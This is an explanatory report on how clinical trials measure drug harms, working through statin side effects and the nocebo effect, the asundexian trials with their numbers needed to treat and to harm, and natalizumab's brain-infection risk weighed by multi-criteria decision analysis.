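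Most results tables count preferred terms. If the doctor wrote "sore legs" instead of "muscle ache", the coder might choose "pain in extremity", and the same harm would appear on a different line of the table. In this invented trial, 1,000 people take a drug that causes muscle trouble and 1,000 take placebo, and nobody has more than one of the events.

| Preferred term | Drug | Placebo | Chance of a gap this large if the drug has no effect |
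|---|---|---|---|
| Myalgia | 16 | 9 | 16% |
| Pain in extremity | 14 | 8 | 20% |
| Muscle spasms | 13 | 7 | 18% |
| Muscular weakness | 11 | 6 | 22% |
| Musculoskeletal discomfort | 10 | 6 | 32% |
| All five combined | 64 | 36 | 0.4% |

None of the five differences is significant, but the combined difference clearly is. Many trial reports also list only events that affect at least 2% or 5% of patients. A 2% cutoff would remove all five lines from the report, although 6.4% of people on the drug had muscle trouble.

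Combining too many terms can also hide a harm, because events the drug causes are diluted by events it doesn't. Reith and colleagues (2026) merged 555 preferred terms into their 66 outcomes. One outcome covered every kind of change in the urine, but the increase was in protein, with no apparent effect on blood cells. Researchers who choose the groups after seeing the results could make a harm appear or disappear, so the team fixed its groups without knowing which treatment each participant had taken.

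CONSORT Harms 2022, a set of reporting rules for randomized trials, is meant to make such choices visible. Authors should define harms as fully as benefits, including how and when they measured them, and explain how they selected any events they hadn't planned to report. They should give the results for each group with a measure of uncertainty, and say so if no harm occurred. Under these rules, the VIGOR report would have had to state that it counted heart attacks for a shorter period than stomach events. But the rules only govern what authors disclose, so symptoms that nobody recorded, such as aches, would still be missing.

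### SAMSON and the nocebo ratio

The woman's doctor also judges whether the statin caused her ache, usually from its timing. If the ache began soon after she started the tablets, went away when she stopped and came back when she restarted, most doctors would blame the drug.

Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) tested this reasoning in the SAMSON trial, reported in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*. They recruited 60 people who had quit statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks. Each person received 12 monthly bottles in random order, of which four contained a statin, four contained a placebo and four were empty. Patients could see that a bottle was empty, but they couldn't tell the statin from the placebo. Every day they scored their symptoms on a phone app from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

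The mean score was 8.0 in months with no tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Patients thus felt clearly worse when they took tablets, but nearly as much worse on placebo as on the statin. Harm that comes from expecting harm is called the nocebo effect, the reverse of the placebo effect. Wood, Howard and Finegold (2020), in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment*, expressed it as a ratio:

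nocebo ratio = (placebo − no tablet) ÷ (statin − no tablet) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 0.9

So about 90% of the extra symptoms on the statin also occurred on placebo. The calculation needs the months without tablets, because the scores of 15.4 and 16.3 alone cannot rule out that these people had aches all the time, whatever they took.

The timing of symptoms did not help identify the statin. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when patients stopped the statin and 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo. Six months after the trial, half of the patients were taking statins again.

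The investigators had planned to calculate a ratio for each patient and average them, which gave 2.2 with a confidence interval from −62 to 67. A patient who scores 10 without tablets, 20 on placebo and 11 on the statin has a ratio of 10, but a statin score of 9 would make it −10. A few such patients make the average meaningless. On an independent statistician's advice, the investigators pooled the scores before calculating the ratio, which gave 0.9, and they published both figures. Changing a primary endpoint during a trial is normally a warning sign, but here the conclusion follows from the three mean scores, which don't depend on how the ratio is calculated.

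SAMSON doesn't rule out a real effect in some people. Patients stopped early because of intolerable symptoms in 22% of statin months and 17% of placebo months. The odds of stopping were 1.48 times as high on the statin, but the interval runs from 0.85 to 2.62, so the odds could be more than twice as high. The trial also tested a single dose of one statin and excluded people whose symptoms took longer than two weeks to appear. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* reports a similar trial with about 150 patients, in which muscle symptoms were no worse on the statin than on placebo. That trial had no months without tablets, so its results can't be used to calculate a nocebo ratio.

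### Muscle pain and diabetes in the large trials

If nobody can reliably tell which aches a statin caused, researchers can still count all the aches in each group and compare the totals. In the 19 trials that Reith and colleagues pooled in 2022, 27.1% of people on a statin and 26.6% on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness over about four years. Nearly all of the difference arose in the first year, when the rate was 1.07 times as high on a statin, an excess of 11 reports per 1,000 people. The share of first-year reports on a statin that the drug actually caused was therefore

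(1.07 − 1) ÷ 1.07 ≈ 6.5%, or about 1 in 15

The same calculation gives a much higher share for myopathy, a rare form of muscle damage. Its rate in the first year was about three times as high on a statin, so the drug caused roughly two-thirds of the cases among people taking one. A doctor who sees myopathy in someone who has just started a statin should suspect the drug, but for an ordinary ache another cause is much more likely.

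Statins also raise blood sugar slightly, which leads to more diagnoses of diabetes. Reith, Preiss and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of statin therapy on diagnoses of new-onset diabetes and worsening glycaemia*, analysed high-intensity treatment, which lowers cholesterol the most, separately from less intensive treatment.

| Treatment | New diabetes per year, statin | New diabetes per year, placebo | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Extra cases per 1,000 people per year |
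|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate intensity | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.10 (1.04–1.16) | 1.2 |
| High intensity | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.36 (1.25–1.48) | 12.7 |

High-intensity statin treatment seems to cause about ten times as many extra cases of diabetes as less intensive treatment, but part of the gap comes from testing. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was available during treatment for 72% of people in the high-intensity trials and 3% in the others, so researchers detected more diabetes in the high-intensity trials even among people on placebo. The background rate was 2.9 times as high and the relative effect 3.6 times as large, which together give the tenfold gap. Reith and colleagues consider testing the main reason for the gap, but by this arithmetic the stronger effect mattered at least as much.

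A small rise in average blood sugar can produce many new diabetes diagnoses because doctors diagnose diabetes at a fixed cutoff. If HbA1c follows a bell curve with a mean of 5.5% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about 4.8% of people are above the cutoff of 6.5%. If everyone's level rises by 0.05 points, the share becomes 5.7%, a relative increase of 19%. In the trials, 62% of the extra cases occurred in the quarter of participants who already had the highest blood sugar.

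### Sixty-six effects from the label

The 2026 analysis used the same 19 trials, with 123,940 participants and a median follow-up of 4.5 years. Reith and colleagues took the remaining side effects from the labels of five statins and compared how often each occurred on a statin and on placebo.

Across the 66 comparisons, the researchers controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results they called significant, at 5%. In the simplest version of this method, analysts rank the results from the least to the most compatible with chance. The limit is 5% ÷ 66 for the first result, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. This is less strict than applying the first limit to every result, so it misses fewer real effects. The statin team used a two-stage version that takes account of which body system each outcome belongs to, and four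 outcomes passed.

| Outcome | Statin, per year | Placebo, per year | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal transaminases (liver enzymes such as ALT) | 0.30% | 0.22% | 1.41 (1.26–1.57) |
| Other abnormal liver tests | 0.25% | 0.20% | 1.26 (1.12–1.41) |
| Changes in the urine | 0.21% | 0.18% | 1.18 (1.04–1.33) |
| Oedema (swelling from fluid) | 1.38% | 1.31% | 1.07 (1.02–1.12) |

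The liver findings are convincing. In four further trials, abnormal transaminases were about twice as common on stronger statin treatment as on weaker treatment. Together, the abnormal liver tests amount to 13 extra cases per 10,000 people per year. Statins did not detectably increase hepatitis or liver failure, but many trials required doctors to stop the tablets when liver enzymes rose too far, which may have prevented worse damage. The lack of a detectable increase is therefore less reassuring for patients whose doctors don't check their enzymes.

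The findings on urine and oedema are weaker because neither was significantly more common on stronger treatment. Also, if statins caused none of the 66 outcomes, chance alone would still produce an average of 0.6 results as extreme as the urine finding.

Memory loss, depression, poor sleep and the other listed effects did not pass the test. Reith and colleagues concluded that regulators should revise the labels.

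### Objections to the trial evidence

Several cardiologists who praised the analysis warned that trial participants differ from ordinary patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Statins cause almost none of the side effects listed* (2026), Héctor Bueno said that such trials tend to leave out women, minorities and older people with several illnesses, and provide little information about interactions with other drugs. Only 28% of the participants in the 19 trials were women. Reith and colleagues had addressed this concern in their muscle analysis, noting that the relative risk was similar in trials that enrolled only people with diabetes, heart failure or kidney failure. This is good evidence against a large difference in relative risk, at least for muscle pain. But the same relative risk means more extra cases among people who have more muscle pain to begin with.

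Critics have also objected to run-in periods, in which everyone takes the statin or a placebo for some weeks before randomization. People who feel unwell may drop out then, leaving a group that tolerates the drug unusually well. Reith and colleagues found a similar first-year increase in muscle symptoms in trials with a statin run-in, a placebo run-in and no run-in. They add that most of the trials finished enrolling before statins were in common use, so few participants could have known they tolerated statins badly. But all the trials excluded anyone with a known serious reaction to a statin.

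The objection that people were questioned about symptoms differently from trial to trial is harder to dismiss. Reith and colleagues reply that the statin and placebo groups within each trial were questioned in the same way, so the comparison between them is fair, and that the relative risk did not depend on how many people reported symptoms. But they would have expected it to be lower where more people did. If a statin gives 1 extra person in 100 muscle pain, the ratio is 1.2 in a trial where 5% of the placebo group report pain and only 1.02 where 50% do. Their only explanation for not finding this pattern is that they had too little data to detect it. The absolute increase certainly depends on the questioning. A 7% relative increase means less than 1 extra report per 1,000 people in the trial with the fewest complaints and about 40 in the trial with the most, so the average of 11 partly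 reflects how people in these trials were questioned.

Another criticism, made in *Statin-related side effects* (2026), a post on a statisticians' forum, is that the 2026 analysis used a statistical approach biased towards missing real harms. The analysis controlled false discoveries, which makes real harms harder to detect, whereas the FDA tolerates false alarms in safety data. This matters little for common complaints. Reith and colleagues calculate that they had about an 80% chance of detecting a 9% increase in an event that affects 1% of people a year, before allowing for the number of comparisons.

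For rare harms, the lack of a significant result in these trials is very weak evidence that statins don't cause them. An event that affects 1 in 10,000 people a year would produce about 26 cases on placebo. If statins raised the rate by half, there would be about 65 cases in both groups together, but reliably detecting such an increase takes about 190. In comments reposted by SMC Korea, the London epidemiologist Ian Douglas noted that some of the listed effects are thought to be even rarer, and that the evidence for them generally comes from case reports.

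Douglas also noted that the analysis was by intention to treat, which can dilute harms. Suppose a statin raises the rate of some harm by 50%, but a quarter of the statin group stop taking it and a tenth of the placebo group start. The ratio of the two groups' rates falls from 1.5 to about 1.3. This dilution could hide a small effect, but not a common, strong one.

Leaving doubtful warnings on a label can also harm patients. After published claims in 2012–13 that statins cause side effects in about a fifth of patients, researchers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the UK stopped taking them within six months. Depending on how many restarted, this could lead to 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events over the following decade.

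## Asundexian, one drug with opposite verdicts in two trials

Doctors who prescribe drugs that prevent blood clots have to weigh one catastrophe against another, which they seldom have to do with statins, because the serious side effects of statins are rare. Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Drugs that prevent these clots also make patients bleed more easily, sometimes inside the skull. *OCEANIC-AF* (Patel, 2024) puts the risk of bleeding on the newer clot-preventing pills at roughly 3% a year. More than a third of the people who should take such a drug are not prescribed one, partly because doctors and patients fear bleeding.

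Bayer developed asundexian to prevent clots with less bleeding. Two large trials tested it, both at 50 mg a day. In the first, patients on asundexian bled far less than patients on an older drug but had almost four times as many strokes. In the second, asundexian prevented about a quarter of ischaemic strokes, and bleeding hardly changed.

### Why factor XI looked like a good target

When an injury opens a blood vessel, a protein called tissue factor comes into contact with the blood and triggers the production of thrombin, the enzyme that makes blood clot. Thrombin activates another protein, factor XI, whose active form, factor XIa, leads to much more thrombin. Bell (2026) explains in *Bayer wins FDA nod for a new kind of blood thinner* that factor XIa plays only a minor part in sealing a wound but helps clots grow and makes them harder to break down. A drug that blocks factor XIa should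 therefore let a clot seal the wound but prevent clots from growing until they block an artery.

Apixaban, the older drug, blocks factor Xa, which helps form both useful and harmful clots. Apixaban causes bleeding by blocking its intended target, so Bayer had to look for a different target.

The early evidence for blocking factor XI was good. *FXI and FXII in experimental stroke and FXI in clinical stroke trials* (Mencl, Langhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in baboons in which antibodies against factor XI didn't stop clots from starting but largely stopped them from growing into the vessel. Sharma (2026), who led the second asundexian trial, notes that people born with too little factor XI have fewer ischaemic strokes and no apparent increase in bleeding in the brain.

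Asundexian's phase 2 trials were a poor guide to its later results. In a trial of 755 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, the 50 mg dose blocked up to 94% of factor XIa activity and caused less bleeding than apixaban, but the trial was far too small to compare strokes. Another trial tested asundexian in 1,808 people who had just had a stroke, and counted new strokes together with silent damage on brain scans. *Factor XI Inhibition for Ischemic Stroke Secondary Prevention*, a review of these drugs, reports that 20% of patients on 50 mg had at least one of these, compared with 19% on placebo. About three-quarters of the events were silent, and these may have hidden an effect on strokes that patients notice. On this evidence, a company might have made the wrong decision both times, backing asundexian for atrial fibrillation and dropping it for stroke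 patients.

### OCEANIC-AF and the non-inferiority margin

In atrial fibrillation, clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. *Asundexian versus Apixaban in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Piccini, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reported OCEANIC-AF, a trial that compared the two drugs in 14,810 patients. Because apixaban is taken twice a day and asundexian once, each patient took one real drug and a placebo version of the other.

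Asundexian would improve on apixaban if it prevented about as many strokes and caused less bleeding. But no trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, because every confidence interval has some width. Researchers running a non-inferiority trial therefore decide beforehand how much benefit they would give up. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin, and the new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the hazard ratio is below it. With a margin of 1.4, a hazard ratio of 1.1 passes if its interval runs from 0.9 to 1.3, but fails if it runs from 0.8 to 1.5, because the drug might then allow 50% more strokes.

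The investigators planned to continue until 340 patients had a stroke or a systemic embolism (a clot that travels to another part of the body), which would give them 90% power. If the drugs were really equally good, that number of events could rule out any hazard ratio above about

e^((1.96 + 1.28) × 2 ÷ √340) ≈ 1.42

where 1.28 is the figure for 90% power. This suggests a margin of around 1.4.

Bleeding was a separate primary endpoint, and asundexian had to cause less of it than apixaban. Statisticians call two endpoints co-primary if a drug has to succeed on both. Researchers don't have to divide the 5% limit on false positives between them, because a lucky result on one endpoint is not enough. However, requiring success on both lowers the trial's power. If a good drug has a 90% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only an 81% chance of passing both.

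An independent committee recommended stopping the trial in November 2023, after a median follow-up of about five months. The excess of strokes was apparent before day 30, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Asundexian Versus Apixaban in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*.

| Outcome | Asundexian | Apixaban | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or systemic embolism | 98 (1.3%) | 26 (0.4%) | 3.79 (2.46–5.83) |
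| Ischaemic stroke alone | 85 (1.1%) | 21 (0.3%) | 4.06 (2.52–6.54) |
| Major bleeding | 17 (0.2%) | 53 (0.7%) | 0.32 (0.18–0.55) |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 3 (<0.1%) | 18 (0.2%) | 0.16 (0.05–0.55) |
| Death from any cause | 60 (0.8%) | 71 (1.0%) | 0.84 (0.60–1.19) |

Trials that stop early because of a large difference tend to overestimate it, and only 26 events occurred on apixaban, so the true ratio may be lower than 3.79. But even the lower end of the confidence interval is far above any reasonable margin.

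Judged on safety alone, asundexian would have looked better than apixaban, even though it was the worse drug. It reduced major bleeding by two-thirds compared with apixaban, and none of the patients who took it bled to death, compared with four on apixaban. A placebo would probably also have caused less bleeding than apixaban. The overall record of adverse events did not show that asundexian was worse either. Serious adverse events occurred in 7.9% of patients on asundexian and 8.1% on apixaban, perhaps because the investigators recorded strokes separately as trial outcomes.

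The trial classed strokes under efficacy and bleeding under safety, but a patient who has a stroke that apixaban would have prevented is also harmed. Patients on asundexian had 72 more strokes and embolisms and 36 fewer major bleeds, so someone would have to consider a bleed twice as bad as a stroke to call the result a draw. (The investigators' combined count of both also favoured apixaban.)

### OCEANIC-STROKE and the approval

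*Asundexian for Secondary Stroke Prevention*, by Sharma, Dong and colleagues, reports the second trial. The trial randomly assigned 12,327 people to asundexian or placebo within 72 hours of an ischaemic stroke or a high-risk "mini-stroke", whose symptoms pass. The ischaemic strokes were caused by clots that did not come from the heart. All participants were also due to take one or two antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin. The median follow-up was about 19 months.

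| Outcome | Asundexian | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic stroke | 384 (6.2%) | 518 (8.4%) | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) |
| Disabling or fatal stroke | 128 (2.1%) | 185 (3.0%) | 0.69 (0.55–0.87) |
| Major bleeding | 117 (1.9%) | 107 (1.7%) | 1.10 (0.85–1.44) |
| Fatal bleeding | 14 (0.2%) | 8 (0.1%) | 1.77 (0.74–4.23) |
| Death from any cause | 248 (4.0%) | 253 (4.1%) | 0.98 (0.83–1.17) |

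The evidence of benefit is strong, although asundexian did not detectably reduce deaths. In the interview *What the OCEANIC-STROKE Data Suggest About Stroke Prevention*, Sharma (2026) adds that strokes on asundexian were less severe. The published counts offer little support for this, since about 32% of patients who had a stroke on asundexian had a disabling or fatal one, compared with 34% on placebo. Asundexian seems to have reduced disabling strokes mainly by reducing the total number of strokes.

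On November 9, 2026, FDA approved asundexian, under the name Sunharbo, for use with antiplatelet drugs in patients like those in the trial. It was the first factor XIa inhibitor approved. FDA said the overall rate of major bleeding was similar in the two groups, but warned that asundexian increased major bleeding in patients over 75 and in the first 90 days of treatment. The drug is not approved for preventing strokes in atrial fibrillation (FDA, 2026).

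### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

A hazard ratio doesn't show how many people benefit. The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many people must take a drug for one more to benefit, and the number needed to harm (NNH) is how many must take it for one more to suffer a harm. Both are 1 divided by the difference between the groups' risks. For OCEANIC-STROKE,

NNT for ischaemic stroke = 1 ÷ (518/6,165 − 384/6,162) = 1 ÷ 0.0217 ≈ 46

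NNH for major bleeding = 1 ÷ (117/6,124 − 107/6,130) = 1 ÷ 0.00165 ≈ 606

So asundexian prevented about 13 ischaemic strokes for each additional major bleed. But in OCEANIC-AF, for every 103 patients who took asundexian instead of apixaban, one more had a stroke or embolism, and for every 204, one fewer had a major bleed.

An NNT depends on how likely patients are to have a stroke without the drug. If asundexian also prevents 26% of strokes in people with a 2% risk, doctors must treat about 190 of them to prevent one. In the trial, patients over 75 had a higher risk than the average participant, and their NNT was about 38. FDA warns of more bleeding in these patients, but they may also have the most to gain. A doctor would also need their NNH to judge whether the drug suits them better or worse than younger patients, and FDA's announcement gives no figures for it.

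The NNT also depends on how long people take the drug.

| Time since the patient joined the trial | Ischaemic stroke, asundexian | Ischaemic stroke, placebo | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.0% | 3.5% | About 177 |
| 1 year | 5.1% | 7.0% | About 53 |
| Whole trial (median 19 months) | 6.2% | 8.4% | About 46 |

Comparing an NNT for one year with an NNH for one month would make almost any drug look good. Asundexian's NNT of 46 and NNH of 606 also cover slightly different periods. The investigators counted strokes in all randomized patients until the end of the trial, but counted bleeds only from a patient's first tablet until two days after the patient permanently stopped treatment. About 26% of patients in each group stopped early, and the median time on treatment was 14.2 months. Rates per year of observation are easier to compare. Patients on asundexian had 16 fewer ischaemic strokes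 and roughly 1 more major bleed per 1,000 patient-years.

The two events being compared should also be about equally bad. A bleed counts as major if it kills the patient, causes symptoms in a critical organ such as the brain, requires a transfusion of at least two units of blood, or lowers haemoglobin by at least 2 grams per decilitre. Many patients recover fully from such a bleed. A stroke may have no lasting effects, or it may leave someone unable to speak. Counting only the worst events gives an NNT of 108 for disabling or fatal strokes and an NNH of about 1,020 for fatal bleeding. The balance still looks favourable, but the NNH is based on a difference of six deaths, which could easily be due to chance.

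### A confidence interval that passes through infinity

The difference in major bleeding could also be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 percentage points more bleeding on asundexian, or one extra patient with a bleed for every 156 treated, to 0.31 points less, or one fewer for every 323. The NNH grows without limit as the difference shrinks towards zero, and is infinite at zero, where the drug causes no extra bleeds. Quoting an NNH of 606 alone would make this very uncertain estimate look precise.

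Sharma and colleagues conclude that asundexian reduced strokes "without a higher risk of major bleeding", but the trial doesn't prove the claim about bleeding. The hazard ratio for major bleeding was 1.10, which was not significantly different from 1, but the confidence interval includes increases of up to 44%. Detecting a true increase of 25% with 80% power would take about 4 × 7.85 ÷ (ln 1.25)², or 630 bleeds, and the trial had 224. The investigators did no formal hypothesis test on safety. To show that asundexian is about as safe as placebo, they would have needed a non-inferiority margin for bleeding, like the one OCEANIC-AF used for strokes, and asundexian would have failed with a margin of 1.25.

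In the interview, Sharma makes the same point about a disappointing result. The reduction in ischaemic strokes in the first 90 days was not significant (hazard ratio 0.84, interval 0.69 to 1.02). He says that only about 40% of the strokes needed to detect the planned difference had occurred, so the trial could easily have missed an early benefit. He is right, and by the same reasoning the trial could have missed an increase in bleeding.

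Still, the average patient probably gains even on pessimistic assumptions. The NNT for stroke has an interval from 32 to 80. If the true NNT is 80 and the true NNH is 156, asundexian prevents about two strokes for each major bleed it causes. The case for the drug is weakest in the first 90 days, when the benefit is uncertain and the FDA found more bleeding. Patients may bleed more then because many of them are taking two antiplatelet drugs.

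Many patients may take asundexian for much longer than the trial lasted, since no one in it was followed for as long as three years. Sharma recommends continuing the drug for as long as the risk of stroke remains. In an editorial quoted by ACC's *OCEANIC-STROKE*, Marion Boulanger calls for studies of 5 or 10 years to see whether the balance of benefit and harm holds.

### Comparator, disease or dose

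The simplest explanation for the opposite verdicts is that OCEANIC-AF compared asundexian with apixaban, while OCEANIC-STROKE compared it with a placebo. Suppose that apixaban prevents 75% of strokes in atrial fibrillation and asundexian prevents 26%, the same share as in OCEANIC-STROKE. Of every 100 strokes that would occur without treatment, 25 would still occur on apixaban and 74 on asundexian, a ratio of about 3.0. That ratio is inside the confidence interval from OCEANIC-AF, so the trials could disagree even if asundexian worked equally well in both diseases. The comparator also affects the bleeding results, since apixaban causes bleeding and a placebo doesn't.

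OCEANIC-AF had no placebo group, so it can't show whether asundexian is better than nothing in atrial fibrillation. This matters for patients who bleed too easily to take standard drugs. Mencl and colleagues point out that a new drug for them wouldn't have to match apixaban. Bayer planned to test asundexian against placebo in about 2,000 such patients but never started the trial. Researchers are now running a similar trial of abelacimab, an antibody against factor XI.

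The comparison with apixaban may also have been unusually hard for asundexian to win. About 83% of the patients in OCEANIC-AF had already taken a clot-preventing drug for more than six weeks, and many had presumably done well on it, much as a run-in period selects people who tolerate a statin. Among these patients the hazard ratio for stroke or embolism was 4.66, against 1.42 in the rest. But the 1.42 comes from only 17 events, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 3.73, so it doesn't justify giving asundexian to new patients.

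The disease may matter too. *Factor XI and XIa Inhibitors*, a review, suggests that clots in atrial fibrillation form mainly because blood stagnates in a pouch of the heart and tissue factor sets off thrombin production, and that factor XI plays a minor role. In a phase 2 trial, patients with atrial fibrillation had somewhat more strokes on abelacimab than on a standard drug. As with the COX-2 drugs, a problem shared by different drugs suggests that their target is the cause, though the abelacimab trial was too small to be sure. OCEANIC-STROKE included a few patients whose strokes turned out to have come from the heart. Of these, 4 of 89 on asundexian and 8 of 107 on placebo had another ischaemic stroke, which is too few to test whether the disease matters.

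Many cardiologists instead blame the dose. In TCTMD's *Asundexian for AF* (2024), C. Michael Gibson of Harvard Medical School called underdosing the consensus view. He described abelacimab and milvexian, another factor XIa inhibitor, as more potent, and he has research grants from companies developing both. Patients in OCEANIC-AF had about 8% of normal factor XI activity left just before their next tablet. Patel suggests that atrial fibrillation may require almost complete suppression. Patients who had strokes had no more activity left than the others, which counts against this explanation, but the researchers had measurements from few of them.

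*The OCEANIC trial journey* (Caso, ten Cate and van Gelder, 2026), two of whose authors helped to lead OCEANIC-AF, cites a small substudy in which apixaban reduced thrombin production in blood samples more than asundexian did. That could mean the dose was too low, or that blocking factor XIa is a weaker way to prevent clots at any dose. The paper also notes that asundexian was the only clot-preventing drug for most patients in OCEANIC-AF, but in OCEANIC-STROKE it was added to antiplatelet drugs, which may work well with it.

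Two trials of milvexian should help distinguish between these explanations, and Mencl and colleagues expect the first results of both in late 2026. One compares 100 mg twice a day with apixaban in 20,284 patients with atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm disorder. The other compares 25 mg twice a day with placebo in 12,532 people who have had a stroke or mini-stroke. If the higher dose protects patients with atrial fibrillation as well as apixaban does, asundexian's dose was probably too low for them. If it doesn't, factor XIa is probably a poor target in that disease. A higher dose could also cause some of the bleeding these drugs were meant to avoid. In an earlier trial in stroke patients also taking antiplatelet drugs, major bleeding seemed somewhat more common at milvexian doses of 50 mg twice a day and above.

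## Natalizumab and lecanemab, weighing unlike benefits and harms

The strokes and major bleeds in the asundexian trials are similar in that both are sudden and can kill or disable. Many other drugs have benefits and harms that are harder to compare. Natalizumab makes attacks of multiple sclerosis much rarer but gives a few patients a dangerous brain infection. Lecanemab slightly slows the decline of people with Alzheimer's disease but makes some patients' brains swell or bleed. Someone has to judge how many prevented attacks make up for one brain infection, because no trial can measure that.

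### Natalizumab's approval, withdrawal and return

In multiple sclerosis, immune cells enter the brain and spinal cord and damage the insulation around nerve fibres. Most patients have relapses, which are attacks of symptoms such as numbness or blurred vision, and many become steadily more disabled. Natalizumab is an antibody that keeps immune cells in the blood from entering the brain.

The main trial, AFFIRM, randomly assigned 627 patients to natalizumab and 315 to placebo, according to *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis* (2006). Over two years, natalizumab reduced the relapse rate by 68% and lasting increases in disability by 42%, as *MRI outcomes in a placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab in relapsing MS* (2007) reports. Relias Media's *Natalizumab Receives Accelerated FDA Approval For MS* says the FDA approved the drug on 23 November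 2004, when the trial had only one year of data.

The manufacturers withdrew natalizumab in 2005 after two patients taking it in a second trial developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) and one of them died. Participants in that trial also took an older drug, interferon beta-1a (*Natalizumab plus interferon beta-1a for relapsing multiple sclerosis*, 2006). PML is a brain infection with the JC virus, which many people carry without harm. Natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain, which probably lets the virus multiply there, so the harm appears to come from the drug's intended effect.

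AFFIRM was too small to reveal the risk of PML. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 627 people could only have ruled out a rate above about 4.8 per 1,000. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab* gives an overall rate of 4.2 per 1,000 in June 2016, after doctors had reported more than 660 cases. About 20% of patients with PML die, and 40% of the survivors are seriously disabled. So roughly 1 in 1,200 patients who take natalizumab dies of PML, and roughly 1 in 740 survives it with serious disability.

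Natalizumab returned to the market in 2006. IMI PROTECT, a European research project on drug safety, attributes this to demand from patients and says regulators imposed strict measures to limit the risk. After more cases in patients who took natalizumab alone, European regulators reassessed the drug in 2009 and kept its approval.

In 2011 natalizumab's prescribing information began to list antibodies against the JC virus, a sign of past infection, as a risk factor for PML. Longer treatment and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system also raise the risk. Doctors can now estimate each patient's risk instead of quoting the average. If half the patients have antibodies and nearly all cases occur among them, an average risk of 4 per 1,000 means a risk of about 8 per 1,000 for that half and close to zero for the other.

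### Adding up unlike effects

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a way of combining such effects in one score. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in 1976, and a project team at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) later adapted it for drugs. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) recommends the method for difficult cases. In its simplest form it has four steps:

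1. Choose the effects that could change the decision.
2. Set a worst and a best realistic value for each effect, and convert each result to a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
3. Give each effect a weight according to how much the whole swing from worst to best matters. The weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its weight and add the results.

In symbols, if x is the result for one effect, v its score and w its weight,

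v = (x − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

total score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Suppose a patient can take natalizumab or a hypothetical drug that prevents a third of relapses and never causes PML. Without treatment, patients like this one average 1.5 relapses in two years. Natalizumab prevents 68% of these relapses, as in AFFIRM, and causes PML in 4 per 1,000 patients over the same period.

| | Worst to best | Natalizumab | Safer drug |
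|---|---|---|---|
| Relapses in two years | 2 to 0 | 0.48 (score 0.76) | 1.0 (score 0.50) |
| PML cases per 1,000 patients | 10 to 0 | 4 (score 0.60) | 0 (score 1.00) |
| Total, weights 0.7 for relapses and 0.3 for PML | | **0.71** | 0.65 |
| Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | | 0.68 | **0.75** |

To set the weights, the patient imagines having the worst value on both scales and being able to improve only one. If going from two relapses to none matters more, that improvement gets 100 points. If cutting the risk of PML from 10 per 1,000 to zero gets 43, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and natalizumab scores higher. For a patient who values the two improvements equally, the safer drug is the better choice.

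Both patients are being reasonable. Among 1,000 people, natalizumab prevents 520 more relapses than the safer drug and causes 4 cases of PML, or one case for every 130 relapses prevented. A case of PML counts as much as about 86 relapses under the first set of weights and 200 under the second. Few people could say confidently which is closer to their own view.

Weights only make sense together with the ranges of the scales. If the PML scale ran from 100 per 1,000 to zero, natalizumab's score on it would rise from 0.60 to 0.96. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, natalizumab would then score higher overall, at 0.86 to 0.75, although nothing about either drug had changed. A swing ten times as large deserves much more weight, but people won't give it more if they are asked only how important PML is to them.

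After calculating the totals, analysts vary each weight to see when the answer changes. Here, natalizumab loses its lead once the weight on PML rises from 30% to about 39%. On its charts, EMA's team colours a result red if a shift of less than 5 points would reverse the answer, yellow if it would take 5 to 15 points, and green if it would take more than 15. The natalizumab result would be yellow, since reversing it takes a shift of about 9 points.

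The antibody test can make the choice of weights less important. For the half of patients without antibodies, natalizumab's PML score is close to 1, so natalizumab beats the safer drug with any weights that count relapses at all. For patients with antibodies and a risk of 8 per 1,000, the score is 0.2, and the safer drug wins by 0.65 to 0.59 even with the first set of weights, reversing the choice made without the test.

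The simple formula gives a fall in risk from 10 to 9 per 1,000 the same value as a fall from 1 to 0, which many patients would dispute. It also assumes that each effect matters separately. Adding disability to the example would favour natalizumab, but if patients dislike relapses partly because they lead to disability, the score would count some of the benefit twice.

### Whose weights?

IMI PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* compared natalizumab with placebo and two older drugs, interferon beta-1a and glatiramer acetate, using weights from patient representatives. Natalizumab scored higher than all three, according to IMI PROTECT's *PrOACT-URL Framework*. This supports the decision to keep natalizumab on the market, but the model used the rate of PML known at the European reassessment, before most of the cases reported by 2016.

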